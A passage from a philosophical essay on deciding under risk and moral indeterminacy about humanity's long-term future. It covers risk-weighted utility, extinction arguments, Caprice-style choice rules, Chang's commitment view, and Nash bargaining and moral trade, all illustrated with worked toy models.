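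Buchak denies that arguments of this kind show her theory to be irrational. Her view that people should evaluate whole paths of choice, instead of each choice in isolation, can partly answer them. Refusing the swap is the best path, so someone who can stick to a plan has no reason to pay the fee. But Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that evaluating choices this way causes a different problem. If people evaluate long courses of action as a whole, Buchak's theory recommends roughly what expected utility theory does. If they don't, it no longer describes a steady attitude to risk.

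The two theories converge when a gamble is repeated because good and bad luck mostly cancel out, leaving little risk to be cautious about. Buchak compares a coin toss that pays $10 or nothing with a sure $4. With r(p) = p², one toss is worth only $2.50. Eight tosses together are worth about $32.15, slightly more than the sure $32, and a hundred are worth about $472, compared with a sure $400.

Buchak accepts this, and replies that attitudes to risk matter most when a choice has very high stakes and can't be repeated. Many decisions about the long-term future are like that. But people facing a single choice are always uncertain about other things too. In Mogensen's example, people can add 2 units of welfare to the world for certain or take an even chance of adding 1 or 4. With r(p) = p², the sure gain scores 2 and the gamble scores 1.75. Now suppose they don't know whether the world already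 contains 0, 5 or 10 units of welfare, and the probabilities are 20, 60 and 20 per cent. The gamble then has the higher total score, 5.57 against 5.4 for the sure gain.

Thoma and Weisberg (2017) argue in *Risk writ large* that if we include the rest of a person's life in the Allais lotteries in one natural way, Buchak's model favours risk instead of caution. Much of the theory's appeal comes from small, isolated examples, but its formula applies to everything the person is uncertain about.

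These arguments suggest that different attitudes to risk lead to different choices less often than the simple example implies. How much less often depends on how uncertain people are about everything their choice does not affect. The arguments don't show that only one attitude is rational.

### Choosing for other people

A policy for the whole future imposes its risks on people who did not choose it. Buchak thinks this changes what the chooser may do. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017), she imagines an acquaintance with a sore shoulder, who is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would slightly help a pulled muscle but do nothing for a spasm. You might reasonably use heat on yourself, but Buchak thinks you should give your acquaintance ice unless you know they would take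 the risk.

She generalises this into the Risk Principle. Under this principle, someone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if they know it. Otherwise, they should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, so that nobody could complain of being exposed to too much risk. Ordinary tastes have no such safe default, such as when someone buying ice cream for a stranger has to choose between chocolate and vanilla.

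Buchak applies the principle to climate policy, because people who haven't been born cannot tell us which risks they would take. In her simple model, an industrious policy has a 5 per cent chance of a disaster worth −10,000 to future people, and otherwise gives them 500. A precautionary policy cuts the chance of disaster to 1 per cent but otherwise gives them nothing. The industrious policy has the higher expected value, −25 compared with −100. But with r(p) = p^2.5, which is close to her limit on reasonable caution, the precautionary policy scores higher, at about −248 compared with −764. She concludes that policies whose main effects fall on future people should be very cautious.

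If this is right, people can agree on a public choice even if their own attitudes differ. They should choose the sure future worth 0.4, since the most cautious reasonable person would value the gamble at only 0.17. But the answer depends on where reasonable caution ends, which Buchak admits is speculative. She also says she does not know why people may complain about too much risk but not about too little. Someone who would have had a superb future under the gamble also loses something when others choose the sure future for them.

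Pettigrew thinks the principle contains some truth but is too strict. If there were only a one in a million chance that your acquaintance would refuse a risk, you could surely take it for them. A government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable citizens think them too dangerous. Pettigrew would instead combine the attitudes of everyone affected and give extra weight to the cautious, at least where there is a risk of harm. This is more plausible, but it no longer produces a single default, because someone has to decide how much extra weight the cautious get.

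### Risk and human survival

Pettigrew argues that caution could have an alarming implication for people who want to maximise total happiness. His model has four possible futures, with values measured in years of extremely happy human life:

| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁹ |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | About 99 per cent | 10¹¹ |
| Extinction within a century | 1 in 100 | 10⁴ |
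| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10¹⁹ |

The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so survival has a very high expected value. But if r(p) is p to the power 1.5, the happy future's weight falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 30 million, while the miserable future's rises to about 1 in 7 million. Avoiding misery then matters more than achieving happiness, and extinction scores better than survival. Mogensen calculates that this reversal begins when the exponent k reaches a value slightly below 1.4. Someone with that attitude is not extremely cautious, since they would value an even chance of 1 or 0 at about 0.38.

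Since many people are at least this cautious, Pettigrew suggests that a principle based on everyone's attitudes might favour extinction too. He is agnostic about that conclusion, but expects many readers to treat it as a reason to reject the model's moral assumptions. The result depends heavily on those assumptions. If art, science and other achievements make a happy future much better, and their absence does not make a miserable one worse, even fairly cautious people might prefer survival.

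Mogensen objects that the model treats extinction as almost free of risk. In many scenarios where humans go extinct, other animals would survive, and their lives could go well or badly. A misaligned AI that caused the extinction might then shape a large part of the universe. There may also be life elsewhere. Mogensen supposes a 60 per cent chance that life exists only on Earth, a 20 per cent chance that the rest of the universe contains happiness worth 10²⁵, and a 20 per cent chance that it contains equally great suffering. With these additions, survival scores better for every whole-number k up to 21. If the universe contains that much suffering, a happy future on Earth makes a very bad total slightly less bad, and cautious people care most about improving the worst cases.

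Mogensen's and Pettigrew's numbers are both crude guesses, but the contrast between their results shows how much the answer depends on what people include in the calculation. It is also strange that the case for human survival should depend on whether distant aliens are happy. A person who maximises expected value doesn't need to know this, because the aliens' welfare adds the same amount to the expected value of human survival and of extinction.

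Mogensen also doubts that respect for other people's attitudes can support Buchak's conclusion about the future. Consider two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both have r(p) = p². They face two policies, adapted here with definite numbers:

| Policy | 89% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: Afryea / Beom-seok | 2.005 / 0.005 | 5.005 / 2.005 | 0.005 / 2.005 |
| Second: Afryea / Beom-seok | 2 / 0 | 2 / 5 | 2 / 0 |
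| Total under first / second | 2.01 / 2 | 7.01 / 7 | 2.01 / 2 |

Both people prefer the second policy. Afryea scores it at 2 and the first policy at 1.995, while Beom-seok scores them at 0.05 and 0.029. Yet the first policy is certain to produce more total welfare. If the point of the Risk Principle is to respect what people would choose for themselves, it should favour the second policy. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel makes a similar objection to Buchak's use of the principle in a theory of fair distribution.

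Pettigrew attributes a conflict of this kind to differences in people's attitudes to risk. That can't be the whole explanation, because Afryea and Beom-seok have the same attitude. The conflict arises because a risk to one person can cancel out a risk to another, so the total can be safer than either person's share.

One could accept the lower total out of respect for both people's preferences. But this requires a score for each person under each policy. Most policies for the long-term future affect who will exist, and someone who might never exist has no welfare in some outcomes, so the formula gives them no score. Mogensen concludes that people who care only about how good outcomes are have been given no reason to adopt Buchak's cautious default. If several attitudes are permissible, impartial people with the same beliefs and values could disagree about whether human survival is worth the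 risk.

Someone who is unsure which attitude to risk is correct might average them. A person who gives equal credence to expected value and to r(p) = p² would score the original gamble at 0.375 and choose the sure future. Mogensen knows of nobody who thinks that people must seek risk on behalf of future generations, while some think they must avoid it. So averaging over the views that require a particular attitude tends to favour caution. But the average depends on how much credence each view gets, and people who disagree about the right attitude are likely to disagree about those credences too.

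### Tiny chances of enormous value

Maximizing expected value can also seem too risky. In Pettigrew's model, a large donation that slightly reduces the risk of extinction raises the probability of the long, happy future by only about 1 in 10 billion, but its expected benefit is still about a billion years of extremely happy life. Saving a hundred young children for certain would add only about 7,000 years of life. Some people accept that the donation is better, while others think it is a mistake to give such a small probability so much weight.

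Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that such results are hard to avoid. In their example, you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. Next he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each deal multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1 per cent, so each seems better than the last. After 50,000 deals, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night.

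Any theory must do at least one of three things:

- *Be reckless.* However good a sure thing is and however tiny a probability, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better.
- *Be timid.* Sometimes no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in the chance of getting it.
- *Give up transitivity.* One option can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

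Someone with Buchak's kind of caution can still be led to accept the devil's deals if value has no upper limit. With r(p) = p², each deal still multiplies the score by about 9.98. If r(p) = pᵏ, k would have to be above 2,300 for someone to refuse the first deal, and even that person could accept if the prizes were larger.

A theory would be timid if it set an upper limit on value or ignored chances below some threshold. But ignoring those chances means that r(p) stays at zero until p reaches the threshold, and Buchak requires r always to rise. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, explains that if r were flat anywhere, improving a possible outcome might not make a gamble any better. Easwaran extends Buchak's theory to allow infinite weight on the worst outcome, but keeps the requirement that any such improvement makes the gamble better.

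Recklessness and timidity both have further problems. Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories imply that any chance of an infinite prize, however small, is better than any guaranteed finite prize. Timid theories can make the best choice depend on events in distant parts of the universe, and they tend to require extreme caution.

One of the three unpalatable options may be true, so the paradox does not prove that there is no correct answer. But the devil's deals also look like a sorites argument. Perhaps there is a deal at which you should stop, but it is vague which one, and that would explain why no particular deal seems to be the mistake. This view would still involve timidity, because however the stopping point were made precise, there would be a point at which you should turn down a far larger prize to avoid losing 0.1 per cent of your chance. It also would not settle where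 people should stop. One person might stop after 100 deals, with about a 90 per cent chance of collecting the prize, and another after 1,000, with a chance of about 37 per cent and a prize 10⁹⁰⁰ times as large.

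## How an agent should choose when morality does not settle the matter

A person who accepts the devil's deals has to stop somewhere, even if nothing makes one stopping point correct. Planners who control the resources for the small future and the vast one must also choose how to use them, though they may know that nothing settles how many modest lives match one excellent life. In the toy model, the number could be anything from 50 to 500. Suppose the planners can create either future, or split the resources equally between the two and waste 1 per cent. The table gives the value of each option in billions of excellent lives.

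| Option | At a rate of 50 | At a rate of 100 | At a rate of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small future | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Vast future | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Half of each | 14.9 | 9.9 | 5.9 |

### Rules for a single choice

The most permissive rule rejects an option only if some alternative is better at every permissible rate. *Should you go with your best guess?*, a forum post about imprecise beliefs, calls a rule of this kind "maximality". None of the three options beats another at every rate, so the planners may choose any of them.

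A stricter rule, which the philosopher Brian Weatherson calls Caprice, allows an option only if it is best on at least one sharpening. The small future is best at rates above 100 and the vast one at rates below 100. Splitting the resources is never best, because the split is worth slightly less than the average of the two futures, and the better future is always worth at least that average. So the planners may choose either future but may not split the resources.

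Susanna Rinard has argued that when an agent's beliefs are indeterminate, it may also be indeterminate how the agent should act. The same could be true of the planners. This may be a correct description of their situation, but Williams points out in *Indeterminate Oughts* that it leaves them with the problem they started with.

They would get more definite advice by treating the rates as merely uncertain and choosing the future with the higher average value. Williams sees the appeal of handling such cases entirely with the general theory of uncertainty. But someone who is uncertain can look for evidence and hope for a particular answer, which makes little sense for someone who knows there is no answer. Averaging also requires weights, and two even-handed ways of weighting these rates favour opposite futures, as the section on hidden answers showed.

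People who think that truth comes in degrees could instead choose the option that is permissible on the largest share of sharpenings. If all rates count equally, they would choose the small future, which is best at 89 per cent of them. But this rule leaves out how much better or worse each option is, and Williams notes that its counterpart for ordinary uncertainty is known to fail. A doctor should prescribe a drug that is sure to cure a patient partially over one with a 60 per cent chance of curing them and a 40 per cent chance of killing them, even though the riskier drug is more likely to be the best treatment.

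A cautious rule could favor either future, depending on the unit of measurement. Isaac Levi proposed, roughly, that people with imprecise beliefs should discard any option that is never best and then choose the one with the best worst case. Measured in excellent lives, the small future is worth 10 billion at every exchange rate, while the vast one might be worth only 2 billion, so the planners would choose the small one. If they measure in modest lives instead, the vast future is worth a trillion at every rate and the small one is worth anything from 500 billion to 5 trillion, so the same rule selects the vast one. To apply the rule, the planners would need a reason to prefer one unit, and people who can't settle the exchange rate are unlikely to have one.

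### Choosing a sharpening arbitrarily

Williams (2014) develops Caprice into a fuller theory in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*. His main example is Alpha, who cares only about Alpha's own welfare and is about to enter a machine. It will alter Alpha's mind and body so much that it will be indeterminate whether the person who comes out, Omega, is Alpha. A broker offers to make Omega rich if Alpha pays $100 now. Otherwise Alpha will spend the money on a party. Paying is worth 100 to Alpha if Alpha is Omega and −100 if not. Keeping the money is worth 10 if Alpha is Omega and −90 if not.

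If the machine gave Alpha an even chance of surviving, paying would have an expected value of 0 and keeping the money would have an expected value of −40, so Alpha should pay. But Alpha's survival is indeterminate, and Williams does not average over the possibilities. Alpha may either pay, which is best if Alpha is Omega, or keep the money, which is best if Alpha is not.

Caprice alone would let Alpha always favour the same sharpening. Williams adds a second rule, Randomize, under which the chance of choosing an act equals the share of sharpenings on which it is best. If the two sharpenings count equally, Alpha has a 50 per cent chance of paying, meaning that many duplicates of Alpha facing the same offer would split evenly. For the planners, Randomize again raises the problem of how to weight the sharpenings. If all rates from 50 to 500 count equally, they should have an 11 per cent chance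 of choosing the vast future. If all values of a modest life from 1/500 to 1/50 of an excellent one count equally, the chance should be 56 per cent.

Picking an option arbitrarily is different from tossing a coin. At a rate of 50, a coin toss between the two futures has an expected value of 15 billion excellent lives, while choosing the vast future is worth 20 billion. At a rate of 500, the toss is worth 6 billion and choosing the small future is worth 10 billion. If the toss has even a slight disadvantage, it is not best at any rate, so the theory forbids it. Yet the theory allows the planners to pick a future arbitrarily, even though this could give each future the same chance as the toss. Williams finds this intriguing and puzzling. He defends it by arguing that people who pick an option make up their minds, which keeps their later choices consistent, while people who toss a coin remain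 neutral. This defence is weaker for groups, whose members could agree in advance to treat the result of a toss as their settled view.

Williams's theory also forbids compromise. Suppose a patient is on the border between life and death. An expensive treatment is best if the patient is alive, and no treatment is best if the patient is dead. If doctors merely didn't know which was true, a cheap, mediocre treatment might be a sensible hedge. But if it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, the cheap treatment is not best on either sharpening, so the theory rules it out, just as it rules out splitting the resources between the two futures. Many people will think this counts against the theory. A defender can reply that hedging makes sense only when there is a fact to be wrong about. But people may also want to split resources because it seems fairer, and the table leaves out fairness.

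Williams argues that an arbitrary choice is acceptable because nobody can criticise it without taking a side. To say that the planners were wrong to choose the vast future, a critic has to assume a rate above 100, which is as arbitrary as the planners' own assumption. A choice is therefore permissible, in a weak sense, if it is not determinately wrong.

This standard may be too weak. If you have promised to bring someone a blue object and can take either a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork, taking the fork is not determinately wrong, but you should obviously take the spoon. Williams replies that a good agent wants to do the right thing *reliably* and will make an arbitrary judgement only when every option requires one. That gives the right result for the spoon, and it also suggests that people should look for ways to avoid indeterminate choices. The planners cannot avoid one, because both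 futures are borderline.

### Swapping a future and swapping back

Caprice can go badly wrong when choices come in a series. Suppose the planners have settled on the small future:

1. They get a chance to switch to the vast future, and they take it. The vast future is better at rates below 100, so this is permissible.
2. A year later they get a chance to switch to a slightly worse small future, with 9.9 billion excellent lives. This is better than the vast future at rates above about 101, so switching is permissible too.

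They have now exchanged 10 billion excellent lives for 9.9 billion, which is worse at every rate. They could repeat this, and if each round trip loses 1 per cent of the excellent lives, 160 round trips would leave only about 2 billion. The losses would stop there, because the vast future is worth at least 2 billion excellent lives at every permissible rate, and exchanging it for fewer would be determinately wrong. A narrower range of rates would limit the losses further but not prevent them.

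*Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (Elga 2010) uses a related argument about choices over time to conclude that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities. One could argue in the same way that they must have a precise exchange rate between modest and excellent lives. Having a precise rate would prevent the loss, but it wouldn't settle which rate the planners should have. Two groups could adopt different precise rates, avoid every bad series of swaps and still create different futures.

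Williams's remedy is for agents to keep track of their past choices. Each choice eliminates the sharpenings on which it was not best, and a later choice must be best on one that remains. When the planners switch to the vast future, they eliminate every rate above 100. At each remaining rate the vast future is worth at least 10 billion excellent lives, so they may not exchange it for 9.9 billion. The same rule protects Alpha from a broker who sells the deal for $100 and then offers $50 to cancel it. Accepting both offers would be worth 5 or −95 to Alpha, which is worse either way than keeping the $100.

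Remembering earlier choices therefore avoids the loss, but it makes what people may do depend on their history. Suppose a second group of planners controlled the vast future only because of a clerical error. They would have the same options and information as the first group, but they would never have made a choice that eliminated any rates. They would be permitted to accept the 9.9 billion excellent lives, while the first group would not, only because of an arbitrary choice it made a year ago.

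It is also unclear how keeping score affects people's beliefs. Lennertz (2022) considers a rule that would require someone with an imprecise belief always to act on the same precise one, and asks in what sense the belief would still be imprecise. A similar question would arise for the planners if they had eliminated all rates but one. Williams offers two answers. On the more modest one, the score is only a record that helps people act consistently, and they still regard the question as open. On the other, which he finds more attractive, they make up their minds. Having chosen the vast future, the planners come to believe that the rate is below 100, although they know they had no grounds for choosing that belief over its opposite.

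### Judging each moment on its own

Sarah Moss rejects the idea that a past choice can bind an agent in this way. *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* (2015) defends the view that what it is rational for you to do now depends only on your present state of mind. If the two groups of planners have the same beliefs and values today, they should be free to make the same choices, however they came to control the vast future.

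Moss argues in *Credal Dilemmas* that decision theory for people with imprecise beliefs should mirror decision theory for people in moral dilemmas. According to Lennertz, she connects a person's choice to the precise view the person identifies with, which the imprecise belief does not determine. This helps explain how someone could reasonably choose differently at different times. Sartre's student might identify with his duty to his mother on Monday and with the Free French on Tuesday. If he has changed his mind, he need not have acted irrationally on either day, even if he ends up taking the more dangerous route.

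One objection is that planners who changed their minds often enough could lose 80 per cent of the excellent lives without ever choosing irrationally. Moss's view gives them some protection. If they expect to swap the vast future for 9.9 billion excellent lives later, they can see when they make the first choice that switching to the vast future will lead to an outcome that is worse at every rate. But the view does not protect them if the second offer comes as a surprise.

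The two views are closer than they seem. If the planners really made up their minds when they chose the vast future, they now believe that the rate is below 100, and Moss can agree that they should refuse the swap while they believe it. The two views still differ on whether the planners may drop that belief without a new reason. I find it hard to see why they may not, since they adopted it without a reason. Williams can answer that beliefs people drop so easily would not prevent the losses that keeping score was meant to prevent.

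People who doubt that rationality makes demands across time also need to explain why consistency seems so important. Cassell (2025), in *Time-slice epistemology for Bayesians*, describes the strategy of finding rules for single moments that produce the same pattern of behaviour when people follow them over time. A planner's present wish to be trustworthy might produce some of that pattern, because it gives the planner a reason today to stand by yesterday's choice, although planners without that wish would lack this reason.

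### Creating a reason by committing

Ruth Chang agrees that earlier choices constrain later ones, and argues for this using a series of swaps like the planners'. But she thinks a person can do more than choose arbitrarily when reasons don't settle the matter. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she attributes hard choices to parity and thinks that a person who faces one can create a new reason by committing to an option, as Sartre's student might by committing himself to his mother.

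In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang uses "normative power" to mean the capacity to create reasons by willing or saying something. For example, you can give yourself a reason to help someone move house by promising to do it. She finds that social practices, moral principles, human interests and values do not adequately explain how an act of will gives people a special freedom to determine their reasons. According to the podcast Then Do Better, she advises people to work out what matters, see how the options bear on it and tally the pros and cons before opening themselves to the possibility of committing.

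Commitment would give the planners a better reason for consistency than the memory of an arbitrary choice, because switching away from a future they had committed to might be a mistake. The idea is most convincing for careers and relationships, where someone's commitment helps make the chosen life a good one. It is less convincing for the two futures, because the planners' commitment to the small future would not make its ten billion lives any better for the people living them. It is therefore hard to see how that commitment could make the small future better from an impartial point of view.

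Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, argues that vagueness can explain the features of hard choices that Chang emphasises. One is that a small improvement to an option does not settle the choice, and the toy model showed how vagueness can produce this. Another is that people may choose either option but must then be consistent, which keeping score explains.

A third feature is that someone who has made a hard choice can go on wondering whether it was right. If you can save only one of two cats from a fire, you may grieve for the other, but you know that you did the best you could. Chang's example of sorting people into "bald" and "not bald" does not produce this worry, but Williams, like Constantinescu, attributes that to the low stakes. After paying the broker, Alpha comes to believe that paying was right, but also knows that the same groundless procedure could easily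 have led to a refusal, which Alpha must now regard as wrong. People tend to keep reopening decisions that they believe they reached by an unreliable method.

This explanation works only if people who choose arbitrarily form a real belief about which option is right. If they are only keeping a record, they have no new judgement to doubt. So Williams's reply to Chang depends on the more controversial version of his own theory. The reply shows that vagueness could account for all three features, but Chang's theory also accounts for them. The theories differ over whether choosing an option can make it better.

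### Choices that later people cannot undo

If arbitrary choices bind later ones, an unimportant choice can settle an important one. Suppose the planners first design a town that can have either 1,000 excellent lives or 100,000 modest ones. They pick the modest lives, which eliminates every rate above 100. Years later they have to choose between 10 billion excellent lives and 2 trillion modest ones. The modest lives are better at any rate below 200, so the planners must now choose them. If they had picked the excellent lives for the town, rates from 100 to 500 would have remained and the larger choice would still have been open. Real choices would rarely have such clear consequences, because planners could usually say they chose the town's design for some other reason, such as its cost.

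A series of small steps can create a similar pressure. Williams imagines someone looking at 99 borderline patches of colour that run from red to orange, with 100 equally good places to draw the line. This person has a 9 per cent chance of calling the 91st patch red if it is the only one they see, but a 90 per cent chance if they have already called the first 90 red. Planners who approve one slightly larger and slightly worse-off population after another may find it just as hard to stop. Under Randomize, the order of the questions does not change the overall chance of drawing the line in any given place. Under Caprice, whoever chooses first can draw the line anywhere within the permissible range, and everyone who keeps to their score has to respect it.

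Williams argues that an agent who ignores the score can end up with a determinate loss. A society that reverses its predecessors' arbitrary decisions can suffer such a loss too, so later generations have some reason to treat those decisions as settled. But people who never made the original choice can fairly ask why someone else's groundless judgement should bind them. On Moss's view it does not, since even a person's own past choices don't bind them in this way. That freedom is of little use if the choice was irreversible. Once the first planners have used up the resources for the small future, their successors cannot create it, whatever they believe about the exchange rate.

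Waiting looks like the obvious answer. Suppose the planners can put off the decision for a year, during which their resources will grow by 1 per cent. Whichever future they eventually choose will be slightly larger, and further reflection might rule out some of the rates. Yet a puzzle that Adam Elga raised for Williams's theory suggests that it forbids waiting. To simplify, suppose that only rates of 50 and 500 are permissible and that the planners know they will choose at random next year:

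| Option | At a rate of 50 | At a rate of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Small future now | 10 | 10 |
| Vast future now | 20 | 2 |
| Wait, then choose at random | 15.15 | 6.06 |

Waiting is not best at either rate, so Caprice rules it out. Williams thinks this is the wrong result and offers several ways to avoid it. One is to judge each choice by whether it belongs to a complete plan that is best on some sharpening. At a rate of 50, the best plan is to wait and then choose the vast future, which is worth 20.2. At a rate of 500, it is to wait and then choose the small one, which is worth 10.1. This test therefore allows waiting. Nobody can plan for every situation that might arise, but people can often tell what such a plan would have them do next. Another solution relies on making up one's mind. At each rate, the planners assume that they will act rationally next year and so make the choice that is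 best at that rate. This gives the same values for waiting, 20.2 and 10.1.

Neither solution works well if other people will make the later choice. Today's planners cannot carry out a plan that depends on their successors' decisions, and they have no reason to assume their successors will settle on the same rate. If the successors are equally likely to choose either future, the values in the table are correct, and Caprice requires today's planners to make an irreversible choice now, even though they have no grounds for preferring either future. Maximality would let them wait, because neither of the other options is better at both rates than waiting.

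## What bargaining settles when reflection does not produce agreement

People who favour different futures can bargain over the outcome instead of leaving it to whoever chooses first. Suppose one group of planners has settled on the view that 50 modest lives are worth one excellent life, another has settled on 500, and no further argument will change either group's mind. The first group wants the vast future and the second wants the small one. If neither can use the resources without the other's cooperation, they will have to negotiate, and the result will depend on more than their values.

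### Dividing the gains from an agreement

The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known theory of such negotiations in 1950. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree. The Nash solution is the deal that gives the largest product when the parties' gains over that point are multiplied together.

Suppose two parties have one unit to divide, and each values its share in proportion to its size. Without a deal, one would get d and the other e. If the party with d takes x, the product is

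(x − d) × (1 − x − e),

which is largest when x = (1 + d − e)/2. If d and e are both zero, each party gets 0.5. If d is 0.6 and e is 0.2, the agreement adds only 0.2 to what they would have had anyway. They share that gain equally, so one ends up with 0.7 and the other with 0.3. The formula treats the parties even-handedly, but it preserves whatever advantage one of them had at the start.

Nash showed that this is the only solution that meets four conditions, which Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, set out roughly as follows:

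- No other available deal is better for one party and at least as good for everyone else.
- Parties in identical positions get the same.
- Multiplying all of one party's utilities by a positive number makes no difference.
- Removing a deal that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference.

Multiplying one party's utilities by a positive constant doesn't change the Nash solution. This makes the solution useful when nobody can put different parties' welfare on a common scale, as with people and digital minds. It compares proportional changes in the parties' gains, so a deal that halves one party's gain beats the original only if it more than doubles the other's.

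But the Nash solution depends heavily on the disagreement point, the baseline from which each group's gains are measured. Suppose the planners can divide their resources between the two futures in any proportion, without waste. The vast-future group values the small future at 10 billion excellent lives and the vast one at 20 billion. The small-future group values them at 10 billion and 2 billion. If neither future would come about without an agreement, the Nash solution gives the vast future only an eighth of the resources. The vast-future group does badly because it thinks the other side's ideal is half as good as its own, while the small-future group thinks the other side's ideal is only a fifth as good. If we instead measure each group's gains from the value it assigns to the future it likes less, the solution is an equal split.

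### When trade removes a conflict

In that example, any change in the division helps one group only by hurting the other. Other conflicts are easier to resolve because the parties care about different things. Suppose one party places 90 per cent of all value on nearby resources and 10 per cent on distant ones, while another places 99 per cent on distant resources and 1 per cent on nearby ones. If each controls half of the nearby resources and half of the distant ones, each gets 0.5 of the value it would get by controlling everything. If they trade so that the first party controls all the nearby resources and the second all the distant ones, the first gets 0.9 and the second gets 0.99. They still disagree about what matters, but neither could gain much more by taking the other's share.

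A weaker party can gain from such a trade too, though less. If the distant view starts with a tenth of all resources, the Nash solution gives the nearby view all the nearby resources and about 45 per cent of the distant ones. The distant view's utility rises from 0.1 to about 0.545, and the nearby view's from 0.9 to about 0.945.

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as any trade that differences in moral views make possible. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and thinks that animals don't matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if Paul gives up meat. Each makes a small sacrifice in return for what is, by their own standards, a larger improvement in the world.

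Even direct opponents can trade if they agree about something else. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Since the donations would largely cancel out, they agree to send all $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. Even if each thinks their own side spends money twice as effectively, the two political donations would together do only as much good, in their view, as $500 for their own side. Each should therefore still prefer the deal if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign.

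Before the 2012 US presidential election, a website called Repledge tried to arrange trades of this kind by matching Republican donations with Democratic ones and sending both to charity. It closed before arranging any, apparently because of unresolved legal questions. Vote-swapping sites had more success in 2000 and 2004, letting a supporter of Ralph Nader in a closely contested state exchange votes with a supporter of the Democratic candidate in a safe state.

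Some deals also need a lottery or a side payment. Ord imagines two people who would achieve more by working together, although each thinks joining the other's project would be slightly worse than working alone. They could toss a coin to choose the project, or one could join the other's project in return for a donation to a cause that the person joining chooses.

Forethought argues that trade could achieve much more if people were dividing up the universe. Most people might be content with a flourishing Milky Way, in which case they could leave the other galaxies to a minority of total utilitarians, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. The same resources might also satisfy more than one view. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could create beings that are both blissful and wise, which the essay calls a hybrid good.

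Trade does much less when each side's ideal is bad by the other's standards. The clash described earlier, between people who want undifferentiated bliss and people who want satisfied preferences, could be like this. The numbers are invented:

| Use of all the resources | Value to the bliss view | Value to the preference view |
|---|---|---|
| Undifferentiated bliss | 1 | −1 |
| Satisfied preferences | −1 | 1 |
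| Half of each | 0 | 0 |
| A compromise neither side much likes | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If each side would otherwise use half the resources as it liked, the Nash solution is the compromise. Both sides gain, but each gets only a tenth of what it would get from its own ideal. More skilled negotiators could not find a better deal.

Views that sound alike can be the hardest to reconcile. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from trading with Claudia than with Bob, because no act of worship honours both gods. The two groups of planners likewise both want to fill the same resources with good lives, so they have nothing to trade unless they also disagree about something else, such as where or when people should live.

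### Compromise when only some people converge

If full convergence is unlikely, partial convergence might be enough. Forethought considers a future in which only a minority, perhaps as few as one person in a million (about 8,000 people today), come to hold the correct moral view and want to act on it. This minority might get most of what it wanted by trading with everyone else.

How well this works depends on what the others want. A minority can do very well among people whose wants are easy to satisfy. For example, if most people don't care about the welfare of digital minds but would lose little by improving it, the few who do care could pay them to improve it. The minority does much worse among people who always want more resources, for whatever purpose. Forethought's rough guess is that the relevant altruists would be about ten times as common among these people as in the whole population.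 If they were one person in a thousand overall, they would still be only about one in a hundred of the people competing for most of the universe.

A bargain may be easier to reach early. While people are still fairly poor, a deal can satisfy many of them by making them rich. Once they are rich, their remaining wants may grow in step with resources, and getting their agreement will take far more. People also don't yet know what they would want after reflection, so they may be more willing now to accept terms that favour no particular view.

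These are reasons to bargain early, but an early bargain leaves out anyone who does not exist yet, including most digital minds. It also binds people to terms they agreed to before working out what they valued. If only a few people hold power when the bargain is made, minority views may not be represented at all. Majority rule does not remove this danger, because a majority could ban something that a minority values highly, even if the majority cares little about it.

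### Trust and threats

Victoria cannot watch everything Paul eats. Ord calls this a problem of factual trust, and suggests that people who break such a deal could forfeit money they had set aside. There is also a problem of counterfactual trust, because Paul might have been about to give up meat anyway, in which case Victoria gets nothing for her payment. A contract that penalises Paul for eating meat cannot establish what he would have done without the contract.

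Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible and to make deals easier to find and negotiate. This would mostly solve the problem of factual trust. It might worsen the problem of counterfactual trust, since a large market for moral trade would reward people for pretending to plan something others hated. Christopher could announce a donation he never meant to make, to get Rebecca to cancel hers.

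Someone who really would do what the other side hates is in an even stronger position. Suppose Alice doesn't care about animals and Bob cares about them a great deal. They have one unit to divide, and without a deal each would get 0.4, so the Nash solution gives them 0.5 each. Alice now commits herself to mistreating large numbers of animals if Bob rejects her terms. Carrying out the threat would lower her payoff by 0.1 and Bob's by 0.6, so their disagreement payoffs become 0.3 and −0.2. The solution now gives Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25, so Bob loses half his share even though no animals are mistreated if they reach a deal.

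Since Alice's share depends on d − e, she benefits from any credible threat that, if carried out, would harm Bob more than it harmed her. Bob is vulnerable because he cares about animals, and if his morality also forbids him to make threats, he can't respond in kind. A group with admirable values could therefore lose most of its resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

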